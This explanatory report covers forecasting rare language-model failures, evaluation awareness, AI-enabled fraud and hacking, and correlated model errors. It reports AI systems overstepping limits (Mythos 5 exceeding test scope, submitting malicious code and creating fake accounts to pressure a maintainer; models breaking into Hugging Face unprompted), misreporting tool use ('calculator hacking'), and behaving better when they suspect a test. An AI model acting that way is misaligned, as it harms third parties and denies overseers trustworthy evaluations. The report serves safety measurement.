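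Jones and colleagues moved from single tokens to behavior that would worry a developer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt today may give dangerous instructions on the 5,000th attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. Two prompts can both get refusals in a test even though one would succeed once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. The forecasting method uses this difference, which a pass-or-fail record doesn't capture.

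The method predicts three quantities for a deployment of n prompts. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers each prompt once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and aggregate risk can differ widely. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and the behavior frequency is zero at a threshold of 50%, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one prompt elicits the behavior, is 63%. An attacker with no reliable jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) could still succeed by trying many weak ones.

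To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the share of prompts above a high score follows a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to prompts too rare for the test to contain. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the best one succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the tenth best once in a million. The tenth best marks the top 1 in 100, and the best marks the top 1 in 1,000. Drawing the line through just these two points gives the following forecast:

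| Rarity of the prompt | Score (ψ) | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −1.24 | 3% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | −0.55 | 18% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.69 to the score. No prompt in the test worked more than once in 1,000 attempts, but a deployment 100 times as large as the test should include one that works 18% of the time.

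Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings for worst-query risk, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten scores.

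Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers, but real instructions can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The method would probably miss the fault in the hospital case, because a sample of 1,000 dosing questions has a 99% chance of not including the combination that triggers the wrong dose. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary questions, and a line through them would not reveal the fault. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as during the test, and they checked forecasts only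 for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with slightly more extrapolation. The extra extrapolation is slight on the graph, but the further the line extends, the more likely the forecast is to miss some kind of prompt that nobody sampled.

### Importance sampling

Researchers can also study rare failures by keeping the prompt fixed and examining the range of possible answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.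 For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

A request counts toward the 74% if even one of its 10,000 answers was bad, so the figure is not a failure rate for individual answers. It does mean that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, tied at 1.6% with one answer per request but were ten percentage points apart with 10,000.

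Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the modification. For one request, the estimate is:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers drawn, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the modified model's. The last term, h(xᵢ), is 1 if an automated judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q gives little weight to answers that are common only because of the modification.

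Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the modified one does so half the time. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the modified model, each gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 draws from the modified model, about 250 answers will be harmful, and the estimate will be 250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Chance variation would usually move the estimate by less than 10%. If the 500 draws came from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answers.

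In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Real weights vary between answers, however, and the method works badly when the modified model rarely makes one of the original's mistakes. Suppose the original also gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, while the modified model gives it once in a million. A run of 500 draws will almost always miss it, and the estimate will be half the true risk. About one run in 2,000 will include it, with a weight of 100, and the estimate will then be around 20%, which is 1,000 times too high. The estimates would average out to the true risk over endless runs, but a developer normally has only one. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing a modified model that stays close to the original.

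The lowest estimates are also hard to check. A brute-force estimate of 0.1%, based on 10,000 answers, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. One published estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to confirm by brute force.

Small changes in wording can change the estimated risk by more than any of this statistical error. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

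To extend their estimates from single prompts to a whole deployment, the researchers used the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate. But the split was random, so versions of the same request presumably ended up in both groups, which makes this task easier than predicting what people will ask after release.

### Estimating the tail of a closed model

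Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and most leading developers keep those private. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and responses. It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones.

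Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the procedure. They wanted the probability that a prompt from a defined random collection would produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses ran to 878 tokens or more. They then made small random changes to the prompts behind that tenth, keeping a change only if the new response was still long enough, until they had a new group of 1,000. In this group the longest tenth reached 1,719 tokens, and in the next group 8,118. In the last group about a third of the responses reached 20,000. Multiplying the fractions gives the estimate:

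0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling with that many would have found about one response over the limit, too few for a useful estimate.

RARETRAP has so far measured only overlong and repetitive responses, which waste money and computing power but are seldom dangerous. A smaller model helps turn random numbers into the test prompts, which are strings of word fragments that hardly resemble what people type. Using a different helper model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Sonnet. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as rates to expect in deployment. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons, but the researchers do not claim that they are accurate for much rarer events.

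Sudden failures pose a further difficulty because no smaller errors lead up to them. Response length increases gradually, so a response of 1,719 tokens is a step toward one of 20,000. The hospital assistant, however, gives correct doses until it reaches the combination that triggers a tenfold error. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on rare events in language models as "still in its infancy".

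### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has instead tried to make the test resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that people have had with an existing model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the bad replies, and their rate is the forecast. After the model is released, the same grader counts bad replies in real conversations, so anyone with the data can check how accurate the forecast was.

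The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, including forbidden sexual content and deception about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the method included a change made after the model's release. Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct 54% of the time.

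A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did about as well overall as the simulation because most rates had hardly changed. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can fix. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective check showed that the simulation would have caught it before release.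 That is encouraging, but the result covers only one behavior, which is fairly common.

Deployment simulation is much less useful for rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterward, on the same principle as importance sampling. New abilities are a common reason to worry about a new model, and they accept that oversampling will not help if none of the old conversations required those abilities.

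Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This loss of accuracy is tolerable for ordinary chat, but nobody has shown that it would be as small for other uses.

### Automated judges and long tasks

Nobody can read a million answers, so most of these methods rely on an automated judge, usually another AI model. Even small error rates in the judge matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million answers there will be 100 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms, so the raw count will be 11 times too high. People can check the 1,100 flagged answers and remove the false alarms.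 But if the judge also missed some failures, people would have to search the other 998,900 answers to find them.

Failures that involve deception are the most likely to be missed. Williams and colleagues give their grader the model's written reasoning, which often reveals what the model is trying to do. They warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or learn to hide their intentions, so the measured failure rate could fall while the real rate stays the same or rises.

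Most of the methods also deal with single answers, whereas companies increasingly use models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Williams and colleagues note that one such task can involve hundreds of actions. If an agent takes 300 actions per task and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious error, about 3% of tasks will include at least one. Real actions are not independent, since an early mistake can lead to others, so we cannot calculate the chance for a whole task from the single-action rate alone.

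Importance sampling also becomes harder for conversations. Angell and colleagues propose extending it by weighting each conversation by the product of the ratios p/q from every turn. If each ratio could vary by a factor of two, the weights after 20 turns could differ by a factor of about a million, and the estimate might depend on one or two runs.

An agent also affects the systems it is connected to, so testing an unreleased agent on live systems may cause the harm that the test was supposed to predict. Disconnecting it avoids this but makes the test less realistic. Williams and colleagues tried a compromise on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second model to imitate the tools' responses. When the second model had enough background, including the original session and the code as it stood at the time, a third model could hardly distinguish simulated sessions from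 real ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the first problem in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

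### When a model suspects a test

Every estimate so far assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, but models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening more widely.

Models can easily spot conventional tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own earlier work into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Many of the tests contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 spontaneously reasoned that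 it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rates in replayed conversations were close to those in real ones, which is one of the better arguments for deployment simulation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an internal Anthropic measure of how often this suspicion appears to shape a real choice. The figure was 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the behavior changes, or in which direction.

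*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1. A developer who saw only the 7% would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate without that line by a factor of about five.

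Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. These findings may be compatible with peralice's, because the added line announced a test and also hinted that the test was about behavior.

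Mythos 5 illustrates how a model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can make its behavior worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real. That seems right, since a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones in a test can make the same mistake after release.

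A test can provide much less evidence about real use if the model recognizes that it is being tested. By the rule of three, 300,000 safe answers in a test would normally put an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the model's failure rate. But suppose the model recognizes 99% of the prompts as test material and always answers those safely. Only the other 3,000 answers then provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognizes every prompt, the test sets no limit on its failure rate in real use.

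Williams and colleagues compare forecasts with real use after release, which can reveal such a gap. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly. This is a sensible safeguard for common misbehavior, but for a failure that could kill many people, the first useful comparison might come only after the disaster.

### From a bad output to severe harm

The expected number of severe harms is N × p × s, where N is the number of uses, p is the chance of a bad output per use, and s is the share of bad outputs that lead to severe harm. Everything measured so far concerns p, and even a perfect estimate of p would not be enough to estimate severe harm.

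The value of s varies enormously between failures. AISI reports that Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 21% of test runs, with no real-world harm. The hospital assistant goes wrong in only 0.001% of answers, but its errors harm some patients every year. Ranking the two by p alone would wrongly put the Mythos 5 failure first.

For instructions that might help someone make a biological weapon, s depends on whether the person asking intends harm, has the skill and materials to act on the answer, and escapes detection. If experts disagree about s by a factor of 1,000, doubling the precision of p barely narrows the range for expected harm. Testing more prompts won't settle the disagreement, because s depends mostly on people and institutions outside the model.

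## How quickly do new abilities spread into fraud and cyberattacks?

When people misuse a model, the share of bad outputs that lead to severe harm depends largely on who has the model and how much an attack costs them. Both can change within months, even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a new ability lets criminals steal $50 million a month until defenders finish a fix, nine months after the ability first appears. If criminals get the ability after six months, they have three months to use it and steal $150 million. If they get it after one month, they steal $400 million. A register that rated only the likelihood and severity of a single attack would give both cases the same entry, because thefts are certain in both and each theft is equally severe. That is a good reason to record speed of spread separately, but the frameworks discussed earlier mostly leave it out. The timing category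 in Slattery and colleagues' Causal Taxonomy, for example, only separates harm before deployment from harm after it.

### Cheap skill and free copies

Fraud and hacking used to require a lot of skilled labor. A thief targeting people in Denmark had to write good Danish or pay someone who could, and breaking into a company's network usually took years of training. A generative model can supply some of that language skill and hacking expertise for the price of the computing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers who use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient.

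Training is the largest cost of a model, and developers pay it only once. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts this cost in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the cheapest finished models run on an ordinary laptop. Copying a finished model is no harder than copying any other large file. A developer can close a criminal's account on a hosted service, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

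The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Rescorla estimates that they have historically trailed the leading closed models by six months to a year. Two recent ones, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, are already competitive on some tasks. Rescorla considers the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective, but sophisticated users can avoid them by switching to an open model. Rescorla therefore thinks preventing misuse by these users is impractical and wants policy to focus on the consequences. If that is right, the months before open models catch up are useful mainly for preparing.

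### When an attempt pays

Criminals have little reason to use a new tool unless it makes money. An attempt is worth making when:

success rate × gain > cost of the attempt

If a scam earns $2,000 from each victim and works on one person in 10,000, it brings in an average of 20 cents per attempt. If each attempt costs $5 in human labor, the scammer loses an average of $4.80 per attempt. If a model does the work for 5 cents, the scammer makes an average of 15 cents. A million attempts would then cost $50,000 and take about $200,000 from 100 people, leaving a profit of $150,000.

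The model in this example is no more persuasive than the person it replaces. But the scam's break-even success rate, which is the cost divided by the gain, has fallen from 1 in 400 to 1 in 40,000. People with less money have also become worth targeting. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the gain had to exceed $50,000 at the old cost but only has to exceed $500 at the new one.

Fraud can spread suddenly once a scam becomes profitable. If the cost of a scam falls from $5 to $1 and then to 25 cents but it would still lose money, a scammer who calculates the return stays away, and the police see nothing unusual. A further drop to 19 cents makes the scam profitable for everyone who has the tool, and the police could not have predicted this from years of records that showed no increase.

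This example simplifies how real scams work. According to the FBI, criminal organizations in Southeast Asia force victims of human trafficking to run many cryptocurrency investment scams, so the $5 figure may be too high. If an attempt already cost 10 cents, the scam was profitable before AI, and the new tool only raises the profit per attempt from 10 cents to 15. Success rates may also fall as people learn to recognize a trick. Someone still has to provide a bank account for the stolen money and move it before the bank freezes it, and a chatbot can't help much with that.

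Banks can make the scam unprofitable at that last step. If they stopped 75% of the payments, the expected gain would fall from 20 cents to 5, and the scammer would only break even. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association for British banks, estimates that in 2025 the industry stopped 70% by value of attempted unauthorized fraud, meaning payments made without the account holder's permission. At that rate, the scammer in the example would still make a profit of one cent per attempt. However, banks find it harder to stop authorized fraud, in which the scammer persuades the victim to send the money.

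Some evidence suggests that attempts are rising faster than successes. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, writes in the same report that scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose 62% in 2025, while UK Finance's members recorded only 7% more cases of authorized fraud. The two counts cover different groups of banks, but if both are representative, the success rate fell by about a third. Either cheaper attempts or better defenses would produce that pattern.

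### Many small losses

The 100 victims in the example don't know about each other, and a police force with one report of a missing $2,000 has little reason to start a large investigation. A billion attempts at the same success rate would take $200 million from 100,000 people, but each report would look just as minor.

British card fraud already consists of many small losses that add up to a large total. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, but the 3.78 million cases in 2025 cost £595 million. That was 44% more cases than in 2018, the worst year for losses, though total losses were 11% lower. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to security measures such as one-time passcodes, which criminals get around by tricking people into revealing them, so AI is not the obvious explanation. For a cardholder who gets £158 back from the bank, the fraud is a minor inconvenience,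 and only someone who adds up the banks' records can see the total.

Organized crime can profit from many small operations. ASIS's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* quotes an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that a single criminal group makes billions of euros a year this way. It puts losses from cyber-enabled fraud in the EU at $64.1 billion in 2025.

Fraud of this kind is therefore a hidden risk but not a tail risk, since the yearly total is large and fairly steady.

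### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to show losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These scams accounted for 22,364 of about a million complaints (2%) and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses (4%). The label covers complaints "reporting AI-related information", so the count depends heavily on whether victims noticed or suspected AI.

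| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (for example, a fake request from the boss to wire money) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
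| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays) | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

Many victims of investment fraud probably don't realize how far AI may be involved. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud demonstrates this, but the gap would also exist if most of these scams didn't use AI. The figure of zero for ransomware losses is also weak evidence, because it comes from only 16 complaints. The FBI warns that some organizations report no loss amount and that its ransomware figures normally leave out lost business.

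Even with a complete count of AI-related losses, we would not know how much AI had added to fraud. A scammer who uses a chatbot to translate a message might otherwise have paid a translator and stolen the same amount. The FBI's figure misses scams in which nobody noticed the AI and includes some that would have happened anyway, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The latest British figures show that payment fraud losses rose 8% from a year earlier to £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from authorized fraud rose 22% to £316 million, with 25% more cases. Losses from unauthorized fraud fell slightly to £343.5 million, with 17% fewer cases. UK Finance, which compiled the figures, sorts losses by type of payment and type of scam, not by the technology used. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers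 use AI to manipulate victims* reports that UK Finance blames AI for creating a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, but this is a judgment about causes, without a separate figure for losses involving AI.

Some reporting omits that distinction. Sputnik's *英媒：英国民众2026上半年因不法人士利用AI诈骗损失约6.6亿英镑* (2026), a Chinese-language story from the Russian state news agency, attributes the entire loss of about £660 million to scammers using AI, but the total includes purchases on stolen cards and other crimes that don't require AI.

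The mix of scams isn't clear evidence of AI's influence either. British losses to impersonation scams in 2025 were the lowest since 2020, and losses to fake chief executives were the lowest since 2021, even though voice cloning and fluent fake emails should be especially useful for impersonating a bank, a police officer or a chief executive. The record losses came from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams, in which the victim means to pay the person who turns out to be a criminal. UK Finance suggests that checks on the recipient's name and warnings during payment work better against impersonation. It also notes that victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realize what has happened, so some of the 2025 losses come from scams that began well before that year.

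Fraud can also rise because people are making more payments. Open Banking (2026) monitors payments made directly from bank accounts through other companies' apps. Firms told it that fraud was growing roughly in line with payments. They thought scams were becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different. As a share of spending, British card fraud in 2025 was at its lowest in at least ten years.

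### Cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

The same break-even calculation applies to attacks on organizations. If an extortion attempt has a 10% chance of producing a $100,000 ransom, its expected gain is $10,000. On average, the attacker would lose money if the attempt required $20,000 of expert labor, but would profit if it required only $2,000. Small organizations that skilled hackers used to ignore could therefore become worth attacking.

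Two of the best-documented cases of 2025 come from Anthropic, which could examine how the attackers had used its models. In August it reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it described an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used Claude to target about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

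Such cases have changed how experts describe the danger. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip points out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms, but the 2026 edition covers real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

Both of Anthropic's cases involved a hosted model, perhaps partly because investigators can see how hosted models are used. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no records with its developer. The public cases therefore can't show how much hacking relies on open models, and the share could be large.

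The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran without some of the safeguards a criminal customer would have faced. Open-weight models offer much less of this protection, so one with similar abilities would be a more serious problem.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to slow the spread of hacking ability by limiting who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a new model it announced on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the accompanying program, Project Glasswing, which limited access to a few major technology companies so they could secure important software before attackers had a similar tool.

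People disagreed about whether the model was dangerous enough to justify this. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A company that had planned its defenses around the trend would have expected this level of ability in about November rather than April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI attributes this partly to their use of results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Several of the older benchmarks were also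 too easy to show a difference between the models.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and companies that search much harder will find more flaws with any reasonably good tool. Epoch AI could not separate the model's effect from that of the spending.

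Defenders report different results. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. In curl, a heavily audited program library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools, but other AI scanners had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves engineers time.

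The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. But Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. A hospital with old software and one part-time technician may be at much greater risk than a large bank.

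Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code openly, and under a restricted release they have a better model than attackers do. But they have to get each repair installed on every machine that needs it, because an attacker can succeed through a single machine that was missed. Rescorla thinks AI currently favors attackers in cybersecurity and may continue to do so for some time. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, repairs would have to be much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

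If open-weight models followed Mythos Preview at the historical lag of six months to a year, they would match it between October 2026 and April 2027. This estimate is rough because the lag describes general ability, and Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploitation. At best, Anthropic's restriction gave the companies in Project Glasswing several months to make repairs before other developers could catch up. Its value depends on how many repairs reached ordinary users in that time.

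### The British forecast for 2025

The UK government's 2023 report *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is a useful check on how well anyone can foresee this spread. It rated digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, as the most likely to appear by 2025 and the highest in impact. It also forecast that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and would let less skilled people carry out attacks they couldn't before.

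The prediction about existing risks looks right. The scams that grew in Britain were old ones, and the number of payment fraud cases rose 37% between 2023 and 2025. Losses rose only 10%, from an unusually low starting point, and remained below their 2021 level. These figures, like the other fraud figures, don't measure how much AI contributed. The extortion of 17 organizations is better evidence for the prediction about skill, if one criminal could not have done it without the model.

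The forecast was also right that open models would not overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025. In July 2026, Rescorla wrote that all the most capable models were still closed.

The government predicted that AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On the forecast's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 25–35%, so the government thought full automation quite possible. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 came close, but people still made the main decisions. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The forecast held for the period it covered but was badly out of date seven months later.

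Other parts of the forecast are difficult to check. The government predicted that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, which is sensible but could hardly turn out wrong. It also expected risks to political systems and societies to become as significant as digital risks by 2025, but a loss of public trust, unlike fraud, does not produce complaints or bank records that analysts can count, even imperfectly.

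## Can generative AI change what a society knows and values without anyone noticing?

Researchers use experiments, simulations and collections of conversations to study shifts in what people know and value. The experiments show that AI can change what individuals believe, write and intend to do, sometimes substantially. The evidence that AI has changed a whole society is much weaker, and some of the most alarming results come from simulations.

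### Many people relying on one model

The average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses because their errors partly cancel. Errors that all point the same way don't cancel. If N forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is only as good as that of a smaller number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

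Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as 3.6 independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same AI model, so ten copies provide about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters. When ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

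Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched a third of the time, since each question had three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people, but that range comes from other research that used different questions.

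In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge the study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also co-wrote. Models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two good students can both miss the hardest exam question without copying from each other. When the researchers reanalyzed the same data and allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared and some of it reversed. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared flaw looks hard. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation seemed to vanish, and it came back as they added more varied models. They can't tell whether question difficulty or shared flaws explain the agreement.

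The dispute matters more to anyone who wants to know whether AI models are too alike than to a doctor who uses one model to check another. If both models give the same wrong answer, the check fails regardless of why they agree.

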